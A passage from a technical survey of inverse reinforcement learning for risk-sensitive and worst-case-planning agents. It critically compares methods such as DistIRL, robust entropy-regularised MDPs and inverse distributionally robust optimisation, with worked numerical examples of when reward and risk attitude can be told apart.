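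The square root's advantage is weaker evidence of caution than it looks, because a flatter curve makes every shortfall smaller, whatever the person's attitude. Someone who reliably collects 72% of the best possible return would have a shortfall of 28% on the straight line, 15% on the square root and 48% on the square, almost exactly the averages in the study. A fairer test would compare how well each utility predicts answers that the learner hasn't seen.

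The separate questionnaire is more informative, because it measures the same people's attitudes in another way. If people applied the same utility to one-off bets and the game, the questionnaire's curve should fit the game well. It did for participant 10, with a shortfall of 2%, but for participant 2 the shortfall was 76%. Lazzati and Metelli write that the square root beat the questionnaire's curve for every participant, but in their figures it did better for 12, tied for one and did worse for two. They attribute the poor fit of the questionnaire's curve to people's difficulty in applying their attitudes over several rounds, and suspect that the square root suits this particular game and would do less well elsewhere. A simpler explanation, also compatible with the results, is that people don't have one stable utility for both tasks.

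They ran TRACTOR-UL on participant 10's answers three times, each time from a different starting curve. The resulting curves had similar shapes but different positions, as expected when a single environment leaves many utilities feasible.

### What each method takes for granted

| | Ratliff and Mazumdar | Lazzati and Metelli |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Known | Known |
| Transition probabilities | Known, or estimated beforehand | The learner can sample them |
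| Attitude | A few parameters of a curve applied to surprises | Any increasing curve applied to the total return |
| Past rewards | Don't affect choices | Can affect choices |
| Mistakes | Softmax, with β fixed in the experiments | None, though Δ leaves room for some |
| Data | States and the actions taken there | Whole trajectories, with their returns |
| Result | One set of parameters | A test of any utility, and one that nearly fits |

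The second method makes weaker assumptions about the shape of the agent's attitude but requires more data. The first handles erratic choices better because it models them explicitly. A model of people would ideally include both a utility of the total return and softmax choice.

Both methods also assume that the agent knows the true probabilities. A passenger who wrongly expects prices to rise will accept an expensive ride, and Ratliff and Mazumdar's learner may infer loss aversion from this. In the lab study, the experimenters avoided this problem by telling participants the odds, which an observer of everyday behaviour usually can't do.

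### Learning the reward as well

Lazzati and Metelli leave learning the reward and the utility together to future work. One reason this is harder is that their planning method adds the running total of rewards to the state, and a learner that doesn't know the reward can't compute that total. It would have to add the entire history of states and actions instead, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

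*Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (Cao, Wu and Xu, 2024) infers utilities together with time preference, rather than with loss aversion. It considers an investor who divides wealth between a stock and a bond and spends some of it over time. The investor has one utility for spending, another for final wealth, and a discount factor that can vary over time, for instance to give more weight to the years when college fees are due. Cao, Wu and Xu give conditions under which both the utilities and the discounting can be inferred from the investor's optimal plan. For a simpler version with a constant discount rate and randomised choices, they prove that the log-likelihood is concave near the true parameters, so a search that starts close enough will find them.

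Their utility applies to the spending in each period rather than to the total. The investor therefore maximises an expected sum of rewards, where each reward is the utility of that period's spending, and a single curve determines both how the investor feels about gambles and how evenly it spreads its spending over time. The result extends ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to an unknown discount factor, but it doesn't separate a reward from an attitude to risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) infers only the discounting and assumes the reward is known. It looks for the discount function that makes two actions equally good at the moments when a person switches from one to the other.

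Even the usual definition of a feasible reward fails for some agents. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) considers agents whose objective is a concave function of how often they visit each state and take each action there. No fixed reward can always reproduce such an objective. In the paper's example, a ship's captain who is prone to steering errors heads for the second-best port because the route to the best one passes too close to dangerous water. A learner that assumes the captain is risk-neutral and makes no errors excludes the captain's true reward from its feasible set, however many voyages it observes.

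## Learning a distribution of rewards from recorded behaviour

The methods described so far give each state and action a fixed reward, so chance affects only what happens next. But the reward can also vary. A robot that grips a fragile object the same way twice may do well once and badly the next time, and an animal's dopamine signals differ between trials even when it does the same thing. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) use these examples in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to motivate DistIRL, which infers a probability distribution of rewards for each state and action. The method works offline, using only recorded behaviour.

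Bayesian methods also produce a distribution of rewards, but its spread usually represents the learner's doubt about a fixed reward. In an example from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner must cross a grid with one tile of unknown reward. On its average estimate, the route through the tile is worth 8.0 and the route around it 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the first figure to 2.7, so a cautious learner goes around the tile. More demonstrations could remove this kind of spread, but they wouldn't reduce the spread of a reward that is truly random.

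### Copying caution without explaining it

Earlier work on risk-averse imitation learning had a more modest aim. It built on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy to act in ways a classifier can't distinguish from the observed agent's. Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) found in *RAIL* that GAIL policies often had more runs with very high cost than the agent they imitated. They added a CVaR penalty, regardless of the agent's own attitude to risk. For a simulated humanoid, the average cost of the worst tenth of runs was −4,591 for the agent, −1,299 for GAIL and −4,640 with the penalty, where lower is better. Lacotte and colleagues objected that this penalty ignores the agent's caution because it compares the learner's worst runs with the agent's average. Their own method copies that caution by comparing the worst runs of both, but like RAIL it doesn't explain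 why the agent was cautious.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, try to match the agent's whole distribution of returns, mostly in settings where the learner knows the reward. Their policies take past rewards into account because a policy that ignores them can produce a distribution far from the agent's, even in a three-step task. DistIRL also compares whole distributions, but uses the comparison to infer the reward.

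### First-order stochastic dominance

Let *F*_*X*(*z*) be the probability that a return *X* is at most *z*. *X* first-order stochastically dominates another return *Y* if *F*_*X*(*z*) ≤ *F*_*Y*(*z*) for every *z*. Equivalently, E[*U*(*X*)] ≥ E[*U*(*Y*)] for every non-decreasing utility function *U*, so an agent that prefers more to less never prefers *Y* to *X*, whatever its attitude to risk.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the agent's average return is at least as high as that of any other policy. Wu and colleagues look for dominance instead. They measure how far the agent's return *A* falls short of dominating the return *L* of the learner's current policy by

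*D* = ∫ max(*F*_*A*(*z*) − *F*_*L*(*z*), 0) d*z* = ∫₀¹ max(*F*_*L*⁻¹(*v*) − *F*_*A*⁻¹(*v*), 0) d*v*.

Here *F*⁻¹(*v*) is a quantile, the level that the return stays at or below in a fraction *v* of runs.

For example, suppose the agent takes a sure 5 and the learner's policy tosses a coin for 10 or nothing. The averages are equal, so a method that matches averages would leave the learner's policy unchanged. But for *z* between 5 and 10, *F*_*A* is 1 and *F*_*L* is 0.5, so *D* = 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Comparing quantiles also gives 2.5, because the coin toss pays 5 more than the sure amount in the half of cases where it wins.

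Dominance is a strict requirement. An agent that takes a sure 4 over the coin doesn't dominate the coin-tosser under its own true rewards, where *D* = 0.5 × 6 = 3. The learner can bring *D* down to zero either by changing the rewards or by taking the 4 itself, depending on the risk measure that guides its policy.

### The risk measure and the training loop

DistIRL trains its policy with a distortion risk measure, which is a weighted average of the quantiles:

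*M*(*Z*) = ∫₀¹ *F*_*Z*⁻¹(*v*) d*h*(*v*),

where *h* rises from 0 to 1. The steeper *h* is near zero, the more the worst returns count. The plain average has *h*(*v*) = *v*, and CVaR has *h*(*v*) = min(*v*/λ, 1). The coin is worth 10(1 − *h*(0.5)), which is 4 for CVaR with λ = 5/6.

If *X* scores at least as well as *Y* on every distortion risk measure, then *X* dominates *Y*. An algorithm can't optimise every measure at once, so Wu and colleagues have the user pick one, and this choice can change the reward inferred from the same behaviour. If the user picks CVaR with λ below 5/6, the learner's policy takes the sure 4 under the true rewards, and *D* is zero. If the user picks the plain average, the policy tosses the coin until the learner changes the rewards, for instance by cutting the prize from 10 to below 8.

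The full method repeats five steps:

1. Take a batch of recorded states and actions.
2. Draw random rewards from the current estimates, both for the recorded actions and for the actions that the learner's policy would take in the same states, and add them up into returns.
3. Update a network that estimates the quantiles of the return after each action.
4. Compute *M* from these quantiles, and move the policy towards softmax choice with *M* in place of the expected return.
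5. Adjust the reward distributions to lower *D*, with a penalty for moving away from a prior distribution such as the standard normal.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed risk measure and under smoothness assumptions, the reward updates approach a point where small changes bring no improvement. They don't claim that this point is the true reward.

Step 2 has a weakness because it works offline. The returns of the learner's policy are sums of rewards in states that the agent reached, so a policy that would steer off the road still gets rewards as if it had stayed on.

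Step 5 uses one distribution to represent both randomness in the reward and the learner's uncertainty about it. Wu and colleagues derive the step as Bayesian inference, so the distribution approximates what the learner should believe about the reward after seeing the data, but the algorithm also uses it as the distribution from which the agent's rewards come. A wide distribution for an action may therefore mean that its reward varies, or only that the recordings contain little evidence about it.

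### A grid, mice and simulated robots

Wu and colleagues first tested DistIRL on a grid of 25 squares with two goals, one reliable and one whose reward was normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1. They recorded ten runs by a risk-averse agent, which chose the reliable goal nine times. DistIRL found both goals and the high variance at the risky one. A Bayesian method that matches only average returns recovered the average rewards reasonably well, apart from some falsely high values in one corner, but missed the variance.

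The second test used recordings of mice that moved freely around an arena without any explicit reward. Earlier researchers had measured dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, during these recordings and had divided the behaviour into short units such as grooming and sniffing. Wu and colleagues treated each unit as a state and the next unit as the action, which gave ten states, ten actions and 159 sequences. They inferred rewards from behaviour alone and compared them with the dopamine measurements. DistIRL with skewed reward distributions matched best, with a correlation of about 0.3 between average inferred reward and average dopamine. Its reward distributions were also closer in shape to the dopamine data than those from the Bayesian method.

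This is the study's only check against measurements of a real animal, and the correlation of 0.3 is modest, since a straight-line fit accounts for about 9% of the variation. Wu and colleagues also chose the skewed family because of earlier findings about dopamine, so the skew was not inferred from the data alone. The comparison also assumes that dopamine measures reward.

In the third test, simulated robots faced occasional large penalties. For example, the two-legged HalfCheetah had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step when it ran above a set speed. Wu and colleagues trained agents to maximise CVaR in these tasks and gave each method ten recorded runs. The table shows the average return.

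| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistIRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Behaviour cloning (copies the recorded actions) | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE (risk-neutral) | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| Offline ML-IRL (risk-neutral) | 826 | 192 | 240 |
| The observed agent | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

DistIRL came close to matching the agent in all three tasks, but it had an advantage over the two risk-neutral methods because its user had specified that the agent was averse to risk. In the usual versions of these tasks, without random penalties, it did slightly better than the other methods on Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah it scored 7,779 against 11,231 for Offline ML-IRL, which had extra data. DistIRL matched that method when given the same amount.

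Wu and colleagues also removed parts of DistIRL one at a time and scored each version on a scale from 0 for the worst version to 1 for the full method. Matching averages instead of using dominance cut the score to 0.22, and then also replacing the random rewards with fixed ones cut it to 0. Most of the benefit in this test came from comparing whole distributions. They didn't try dominance with fixed rewards, so the test doesn't show that the rewards need to be random.

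### A variable reward or a cautious agent

In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the user supplies the risk measure, which is CVaR with λ = 0.05 in the listed settings. Wu and colleagues leave learning the risk measure to future work. They write in the plain-language summary that the trained policies can prefer reliable actions "when the demonstrations suggest caution", but the algorithm doesn't infer caution from the demonstrations.

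This matters because the learner never sees the rewards. It sees only that the agent tends to avoid the risky goal, which could happen because the reward there varies a lot, because the agent is very cautious or because the reward is low. For a normally distributed reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ, CVaR is μ − *k*σ, where *k* depends only on λ. It is 2.06 for λ = 0.05, 0.80 for λ = 0.5 and zero for a risk-neutral agent. The following three agents all value one visit to the risky goal equally:

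| Agent | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Worth of one visit | Worth of four visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, λ = 0.05 | 1 | 1 | −1.06 | −0.13 |
| CVaR, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 2.59 | −1.06 | −0.13 |
| Risk-neutral | −1.06 | Any | −1.06 | −4.25 |

The last column assumes that the rewards are independent and that the agent applies CVaR to their total, so that good and bad draws partly cancel. Repeated visits then distinguish the risk-neutral agent from the other two, but not those two from each other, because only the product *k*σ affects their choices. If the agents instead apply CVaR at each step, as in Wu and colleagues' convergence proofs, all three value four visits at −4.25, so repeated visits don't help distinguish them.

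To separate *k* from σ, the learner needs a gamble with a known spread, such as a known chance of reaching one of two places with fixed rewards. Without one, the inferred spread depends on the attitude to risk the user assumed. Nobody measured the mice's attitude to risk, and assuming λ = 0.5 instead of 0.05 could make the spread inferred from the same avoidance 2.6 times as large.

Trying several risk measures and keeping the one with the highest average return requires the true reward, which is what the learner is trying to find. Even with the true reward, such a comparison can rule out a badly wrong attitude to risk but may not separate similar ones. On HalfCheetah, Wu and colleagues report average returns of 3,540 for λ = 0.05, 3,384 for λ = 0.5 and 2,851 for λ = 0.9, while a strongly risk-seeking measure scored only 445. The scores for 0.05 and 0.5 are too close to separate a very cautious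 agent from a moderately cautious one. The figure for 0.05 is also doubtful, because it matches the observed agent's score in the main comparison, including the margin of error, while DistIRL scored 3,469 there.

### Valuations and risk in auctions

In some markets, the structure of the reward makes it more practical to estimate both the reward and the attitude to uncertainty. *Inferring Heterogeneous Private Valuations from Offline Market Data via Entropic Risk-Sensitive Utility Maximization* (Qian and Yu, 2026) studies double auctions, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets an asking price. A buyer's reward for a purchase is its private valuation of the item minus the price. The learner sees the prices, so the valuation is the only unknown part of the reward, and the reward's scale is fixed because it is measured in money.

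Qian and Yu assume that buyers have an exponential attitude to risk in their total reward, with parameter γ (1/θ in the earlier notation). Buyers avoid risk when γ is positive and seek it when γ is negative. For example, an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth about 25 to a buyer with γ = 0.025 and about 75 to one with γ = −0.025.

An error in γ causes an error in the inferred valuations. Suppose a buyer makes a single bid, whose chance of success is proportional to its size. A cautious buyer bids closer to its valuation to improve its chance of getting the item. A bid of 30 therefore implies a valuation of 52 if the buyer is cautious (γ = 0.025), 60 if it is risk-neutral and 85 if it is risk-seeking (γ = −0.025).

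The method has three stages:

1. A network learns from past bids and asking prices to predict what traders will do next. Copies of it then act as the other traders in a simulated market.
2. A bidding agent practises in this market with many different valuations and learns a bidding strategy for a given γ.
3. For each buyer, the learner finds the valuations that make the recorded bids most likely under this strategy. An outer search repeats the last two stages for different values of γ and looks for the one that fits best.

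The data come from more than 9,000 experimental markets. The experimenters assigned each participant's valuation, so the learner's estimates can be compared with the true values. The average absolute error was 22.6, against 56.6 for the best of eight other methods, and the mean squared error was 1,033, against 4,123.

The evidence about risk is weaker than the evidence about valuations. Strategies trained with γ = −0.025 gave more accurate valuations than those trained with γ = 0.025, which made most valuations too low. Qian and Yu conclude that a risk-seeking agent describes the buyers better. But they fit one γ to all buyers, have no separate measure of any buyer's attitude to risk, and don't include a risk-neutral version of their method among the eight alternatives, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from γ.

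Low bids also have other explanations. The method assumes that buyers forecast the market as the simulator does, so a buyer who bids low because they wrongly expect prices to fall could look risk-seeking. Qian and Yu also speed up training by giving the simulated bidder small bonuses for bidding above a threshold when a profitable purchase is available, and penalising it for staying inactive. If these incentives, which real buyers don't have, make the simulated bidder bid too aggressively, a negative γ may partly be correcting for that.

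## Inferring the reward of an agent that plans for the worst case

Inverse methods usually assume that the observed agent knows how likely each outcome is. Mai and Jaillet (2021), in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, drop this assumption and infer the reward of a robust agent.

### Worst-case planning with softmax choice

If a robust agent always took its best action, a single slip would contradict the learner's model. Mai and Jaillet therefore give the agent a small bonus for being unpredictable. Whenever it takes action *a* in state *s*, it collects −τ log π(*a* | *s*) on top of its reward, so unlikely actions earn more. The agent maximises the worst-case expected sum of rewards and bonuses. Let

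*W*(*s*, *a*) = min over *p* in 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of Σ *p*(*s′*)*V*(*s′*)

be the worst-case average value of the next state, where 𝒫(*s*, *a*) is the agent's uncertainty set. The values and the policy are then

*V*(*s*) = τ log Σ e^([*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*W*(*s*, *a*)]/τ), summed over the actions *a*,

π(*a* | *s*) = e^([*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*W*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)]/τ).

This is ordinary softmax choice, except that *W* is a minimum instead of a plain average. This simple form requires the worst case to be chosen separately for each state and action. Randomising among the actions then can't change the worst case for any of them, so the agent can work out every *W*(*s*, *a*) before choosing its action probabilities.

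If all the actions in a state must share one worst case, the policy is still a softmax, but finding the worst case is harder and the proof needs a convex set. For sets that are not rectangular at all, Mai and Jaillet show that the bonus doesn't make planning easier. Multiplying all the rewards by a huge number makes the bonus negligible, so a fast method for the noisy agent would also solve the problem without noise, which is NP-hard.

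Few people would say that they enjoy being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists derive the same softmax formula from an agent that never randomises. In the economists' models, part of each action's reward varies between occasions and is visible only to the agent. The agent always takes the best action, but its choices look random to an observer. If the hidden parts follow an extreme-value distribution, these choices have exactly the softmax probabilities. The learner can use the formula whether the agent enjoys being unpredictable or has rewards that are partly hidden.

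To infer the reward, the learner repeats four steps:

1. Guess the parameters of the reward.
2. Start from any values *V* and apply the equation above until they settle. If the uncertainty set limits the relative entropy from a benchmark, each minimum takes a one-dimensional search for how far to tilt the benchmark towards bad outcomes.
3. Add up log π(*a* | *s*) over the recorded actions.
4. Change the parameters to raise this total.

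Approximate planning is good enough if the recordings are short. When τ = 1, an error of at most δ in the values changes the log-likelihood of a path of *K* actions by at most 2γδ*K*. In the worst case, the extra search multiplies the computing time by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy.

### Tests in which the learner knew the set

Mai and Jaillet tested the method on two simulated tasks. Objectworld is a grid with randomly placed coloured objects, where the agent can stay put or step in four directions. In the highway task, the agent drives at up to four times the speed of the traffic on a three-lane road, among cars and motorcycles that may belong to civilians or the police. The demonstrations were eight-step paths by robust agents. Some agents chose actions by softmax, and others always took the best action. Each agent planned for the worst transition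 distribution within a relative entropy ε of the true one, and ε ranged from 0 to 0.1.

A radius of 0.1 allows large changes in probability. The agent can treat an even chance of winning as 28%, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster as about 1 in 27. The cautious driver, who treats a 1 in 1,000 chance as 1 in 40, has a radius of about 0.057.

Mai and Jaillet compared the robust method with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard algorithm that assumes softmax choice and known probabilities. They scored each method by how much its learned policy lost under the agent's true reward, in the original environment and in new random ones, and repeated every test eight times. The robust method did better throughout, especially in Objectworld, and its lead grew with ε.

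However, they gave the learner the uncertainty set, including its centre and radius. The tests therefore show how much worse a learner does if it assumes the wrong planner when the right one is available, but not whether it could discover that an agent is robust, or how well the method works with the wrong radius. A learner that assumes a radius of 0.1 for an agent that trusts its model could make the opposite mistake and infer too strong a taste for risky actions.

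### Three explanations of one policy

In a single environment, nothing in the policy reveals that the agent is robust. Let *p*₀ be the benchmark model and *q*\* the transition probabilities that give the minimum in *W*. Three different agents then have exactly the same policy:

| Agent | Reward | Plans with |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case planner | *r*(*s*, *a*) | The worst case in 𝒫(*s*, *a*) |
| Fixed believer | *r*(*s*, *a*) | *q*\* |
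| Neutral agent with other tastes | *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ [*q*\*(*s′*) − *p*₀(*s′*)]*V*(*s′*) | *p*₀ |

The worst-case planner's values *V* also solve the other two agents' equations. Substituting *V* into the fixed believer's equation gives action *a* the value *r* + γ Σ *q*\**V*, which equals *r* + γ*W* by the definition of *q*\*. In the neutral agent's equation, adding γ Σ *p*₀*V* to the reward cancels the benchmark term and again leaves *r* + γ Σ *q*\**V*. Each equation has only one solution, so all three agents assign the same value to each action and choose it equally often.

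If the benchmark belongs to the uncertainty set, the neutral agent's extra term is never positive, because *q*\* gives the lowest average in the set. The term is zero for an action with a certain outcome. An observer who assumes risk neutrality will therefore infer that the agent dislikes actions whose outcomes are uncertain and differ in value.

For the cautious driver, closing the gap saves time worth 10 units and risks a loss of 500. Ignoring discounting, the worst-case planner values closing the gap at 10 − 500/40 = −2.5, as does a driver who believes the chance of the loss is 1 in 40. The extra term is −500 × (1/40 − 1/1,000) = −12. A neutral driver who knows the true chance is 1 in 1,000, but dislikes being close to other cars by 12 units, also values closing the gap at 10 − 12 − 0.5 = −2.5. If keeping the gap is worth 0 and τ = 1, all three drivers close it 7.6% of the time.

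The drivers differ once the circumstances change. Suppose better airbags halve the loss from a collision to 250 units. Or suppose someone offers the driver a bet that has a price of 5 units and pays 500 units if the lead car brakes hard enough to have caused a collision. The table gives the value of each option to the driver.

| Option | Worst-case planner | Fixed believer | Neutral driver |
|---|---|---|---|
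| Closing the gap, loss of 500 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Closing the gap, loss of 250 | 3.75 | 3.75 | −2.25 |
| The bet on braking | −5 | 7.5 | −4.5 |

The neutral driver still prefers to keep the gap because the 12-unit dislike does not depend on the damage. Only the fixed believer values the bet above zero. The worst-case planner acts as if hard braking were likely when it would lower the planner's reward and impossible when it would raise it, as agent B did with the two colours of ball.

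The extra term in the neutral agent's reward also explains why a wrong assumption about how the agent plans can go unnoticed. If the reward can take any value for each state and action, a risk-neutral method can reproduce a robust agent's policy perfectly in the environment where it learned. But the inferred reward includes the term γ Σ (*q*\* − *p*₀)*V*, which depends on the agent's later prospects, so the reward becomes wrong when those prospects change. In Mai and Jaillet's tests, the learner calculated the reward from a set of parameters, which may not have been flexible enough to represent this term. That would help to explain why the standard method did worse even in its original environment.

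### Counting the unknowns

For a softmax agent with known transition probabilities, Cao and colleagues found one missing number for each state. Their argument extends to a robust agent. Choose any uncertainty set and any values *V*, and define

*r*(*s*, *a*) = τ log π(*a* | *s*) + *V*(*s*) − γ*W*(*s*, *a*).

A robust agent with this reward has the observed policy π, because *r* + γ*W* equals τ log π + *V* and the probabilities π sum to 1 in each state. So the policy is consistent with every uncertainty set, including one that contains only the benchmark.

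The policy still supplies only |*S*|(|*A*| − 1) numbers, where |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions. The learner must infer |*S*||*A*| rewards and, if it doesn't know the uncertainty set, |*S*||*A*| worst-case values *W*. With 100 states and 4 actions, a learner that doesn't know the set has 300 numbers for 800 unknowns, even if it knows τ and γ. If it knows the set, *V* determines *W*, and it lacks only 100 numbers, as it would for a risk-neutral agent.

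By definition, a worst-case value can't be lower than the value of the worst state. It also can't be higher than the average under the benchmark if the set contains the benchmark. These limits are inequalities, so they narrow the range of possible rewards but don't identify a single one.

Observing a robust agent in a second environment doesn't necessarily help. For risk-neutral softmax agents, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites results showing that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics are enough to resolve the ambiguity in the reward. But if a robust agent's uncertainty set in the new environment has no known relation to the old one, the second environment gives the learner 300 more numbers and adds 400 unknowns. The learner therefore has to assume some link between the sets. For example, if the agent uses the same relative-entropy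 radius everywhere, around benchmarks that the learner knows, only one unknown number describes the agent's attitude to uncertainty.

### When the worst case is known

Observing the worst-case model *q*\* directly might help a learner, but Christensen proved that, in the penalised model, many combinations of a benchmark and a penalty parameter θ lead to the same worst case.

A simple version has a formula. Suppose that a consumer's utility is the logarithm of consumption, and that the benchmark gives the logarithm of consumption a normally distributed growth each year, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, independently of earlier years. The worst case has the same spread and a lower mean:

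μ\* = μ − σ²/[θ(1 − γ)].

Let σ be 2% and γ be 0.98. A consumer who expects growth of 2% and has θ = 2 acts as though growth will average 1%. A consumer who expects 3% and has θ = 1 acts the same way, as does one who expects 1% and has no fear of being wrong. All three would pay the same for any asset whose payoff depends only on consumption growth.

Christensen's general proof uses the same trade-off. For any θ, he distorts the original benchmark just enough that the consumer's new degree of pessimism produces the same worst case. He compares this with John Rust's older result that choices in a Markov decision process can't identify both beliefs and preferences if both are free to vary.

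If the learner fixes the benchmark, however, there is exactly one worst-case model for each θ and discount factor, provided that the growth of the consumer's utility has thin tails. This condition matters for models of rare economic disasters. If the frequency of disasters varies in a certain way, the equation for the consumer's future value can have no solution or two solutions of the usual form. A learner that fitted such a model could get a worst case that depended on which solution its software found.

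With the benchmark fixed, asset prices also distinguish the true θ and discount factor, though only from nearby values. This roughly requires that small changes in θ and the discount factor affect the predicted prices differently, so that a change in one can't offset a change in the other.

Christensen also applies the method to consumption data, using a benchmark that combines several forecasting models and reweights them as conditions change. The estimated worst case puts more probability on low consumption growth, and its lower tail becomes much fatter in bad times. In earlier researchers' linear models, the consumer is equally pessimistic in good times and bad. The benchmark therefore affects the estimate of how fear varies over time as much as it affects the estimate of its average level.

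### Caution that looks like patience

An agent's distrust of its model can also look like patience. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* (Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, 1999) studies a consumer who divides an uncertain income between spending and saving. The consumer's utility is quadratic, which rules out the usual motive for precautionary saving. But a consumer who distrusts the model of future income prepares for a lower income than it predicts, and so saves more, as a more patient consumer would.

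QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings*, a lecture on this model, gives a formula for the trade-off. Let the gross interest rate be 1/γ, so that a consumer with discount factor γ and no fear plans to keep spending level on average. A fearful consumer makes exactly the same choices if its discount factor is

γ̂ = γ − α²γ/[θ(1 − γ)],

where α² is the variance of unexpected changes in consumption and θ is the price for each squared unit of distortion in the average income shock. For normally distributed shocks, this is the relative-entropy penalty apart from a factor of two. The formula holds as long as θ isn't too small.

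In QuantEcon's example, γ is 0.95 and α² is about 0.0227. If θ is 20, the fearful consumer needs a discount factor of 0.928 to behave like the fearless one, because its impatience has to offset its extra saving. Conversely, if the fearful consumer has a discount factor of 0.95, the corresponding formula gives a discount factor of about 0.967 for a fearless consumer who behaves the same way. An observer who ignores fear will therefore overestimate the consumer's patience.

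Hansen and co-workers fitted the version without fear to US consumption and investment from 1970 to 1996 and estimated a quarterly discount factor of 0.997. A slightly less patient consumer with some fear would fit the same data equally well. QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model* extends the result to a population of consumers who disagree about the process that generates their incomes but all save in the same way.

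The equivalence depends on the variance of income, however. With quadratic utility, the fearless consumer follows the same spending rule however volatile its income is, but the fearful consumer saves more when its income becomes more volatile, because mistakes in its model matter more. The learner can therefore tell the two apart if it observes both before and after such a change and their preferences stay the same.

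Asset prices provide other evidence, since they include a charge for both known risk and uncertainty about the model. In *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002) also limit the fear parameter θ by asking how easily data could distinguish the worst case from the benchmark. If a moderate amount of data would almost always reveal that the worst case is false, a sensible consumer has little reason to fear it. This is an assumption about which fears are reasonable, so it can narrow the range of θ but can't show what a particular consumer fears.

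### Recovering the size of the uncertainty set

The problem is easier when the learner knows everything about the agent except how cautious it is. *Revealing Decision Conservativeness Through Inverse Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studies operators of electricity grids, who must keep power lines within their limits even though demand and renewable output are hard to forecast. The operator guards against every distribution of forecast errors within a certain radius of the distribution of past errors. The radius is measured in Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The learner knows the costs, the grid, the past errors and the risk the operator tolerates, and tries to infer the radius from the operator's schedule.

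For example, suppose there is one line, the errors have no upper limit, and the worst 5% of past errors average 20 megawatts. The operator's rule is to keep enough spare capacity to cover this average in the worst case. With a radius of 0.1 megawatts, the worst case puts all the movement into the worst 5%, which raises their average by 0.1/0.05 = 2 megawatts. The operator therefore keeps 22 megawatts spare, and an observer who sees this can work backwards to the radius of 0.1 megawatts.

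If the line has 50 megawatts spare at no extra cost, the observer learns only that the radius is at most 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. Li and colleagues' method finds the largest radius that fits, so it would return 1.5 whatever the true radius was.

In their general problem, Li and colleagues write down the conditions for the observed schedule to be optimal and solve them for the radius. They state that, for the answer to be correct, the safety requirement must restrict the schedule and the true radius must be too small for the set to contain every possible distribution of errors. The learner can't check either condition directly, but it can set a very high upper limit on the radius and treat an answer at that limit as a warning.

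On a small test grid, the method recovered radii from 0 to 0.2 exactly. When the true radius was 0.5, large enough to include every distribution, the method returned its upper limit of 100. It failed in the same way when Li and colleagues tripled the capacity of the lines, so that the safety requirement no longer mattered, and when the record contained 15 or fewer past errors. On a model of New York's grid with 335 generators, it found the right radius in all 48 hourly tests and took about 400 seconds on average.

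The demand data for New York were real, but Li and colleagues generated the schedules with their own model and a radius they had chosen, so the tests don't show how cautious New York's operators are. An operator who trusts the record completely, but plans for a smaller fraction of the worst errors, could also keep 22 megawatts spare. Li and colleagues suggest treating other unknown quantities, such as costs, as extra variables kept close to an initial guess. When several combinations of values fit the schedule, the one the learner reports will depend on that guess.

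If the operator's radius stays constant but the radius inferred from each schedule varies, Li and colleagues recommend keeping the smallest. A requirement that doesn't restrict the schedule can only make the inferred radius too large, so the smallest value is the most likely to come from a schedule that was affected by the operator's caution.

### Uncertainty about whole environments

In a rectangular set, the agent's doubts about different states and actions are unrelated. In Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesian theory, an agent's uncertainty can instead cover whole environments. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after any history of actions and observations. In the simplest version, the agent has a set ℰ of environments and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected return over ℰ.

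Let *V*(π, *e*) be the expected return of policy π in environment *e*. If the agent chooses π, the learner knows that

min over *e* in ℰ of *V*(π, *e*) ≥ min over *e* in ℰ of *V*(π′, *e*)

for every other policy π′. These inequalities are all that an optimal policy supplies. A softmax agent's probabilities also show how much better one action is than another, since the difference in worth is τ log[π(*a* | *s*)/π(*b* | *s*)]. An optimal agent would choose the same policy whether it was better by a hair or by a thousand units.

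An observer can't tell from an agent's behaviour whether it plans for the worst case over a set of environments or over the set's convex hull, which also contains every mixture of those environments. For example, suppose that one environment has only timid drivers, another has only reckless ones, and in a third a coin toss at the start decides which kind the agent will meet. Any policy's expected return in the third environment is the average of its expected returns in the other two, so it can't be lower than both. Adding the third environment therefore leaves the worst case of every policy unchanged, and the agent makes the same choices, whatever its reward. For the same reason, Mai and Jaillet don't need convexity when each action has its own worst case. This ambiguity is harmless for a learner, because both sets lead to the same predictions.

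Links between the outcomes of different actions affect behaviour. Suppose that a prize worth 10 is behind one of two doors, and that the agent can open one door or take a sure 4. If it knows that exactly one door has the prize, either door could be empty, but choosing between them by tossing a coin guarantees an expected return of 5, so the agent tosses the coin. If it thinks that both doors could be empty, tossing a coin doesn't help, and it takes the 4. A learner that assumes a separate worst case for each action would expect the agent to take the 4 in both cases.

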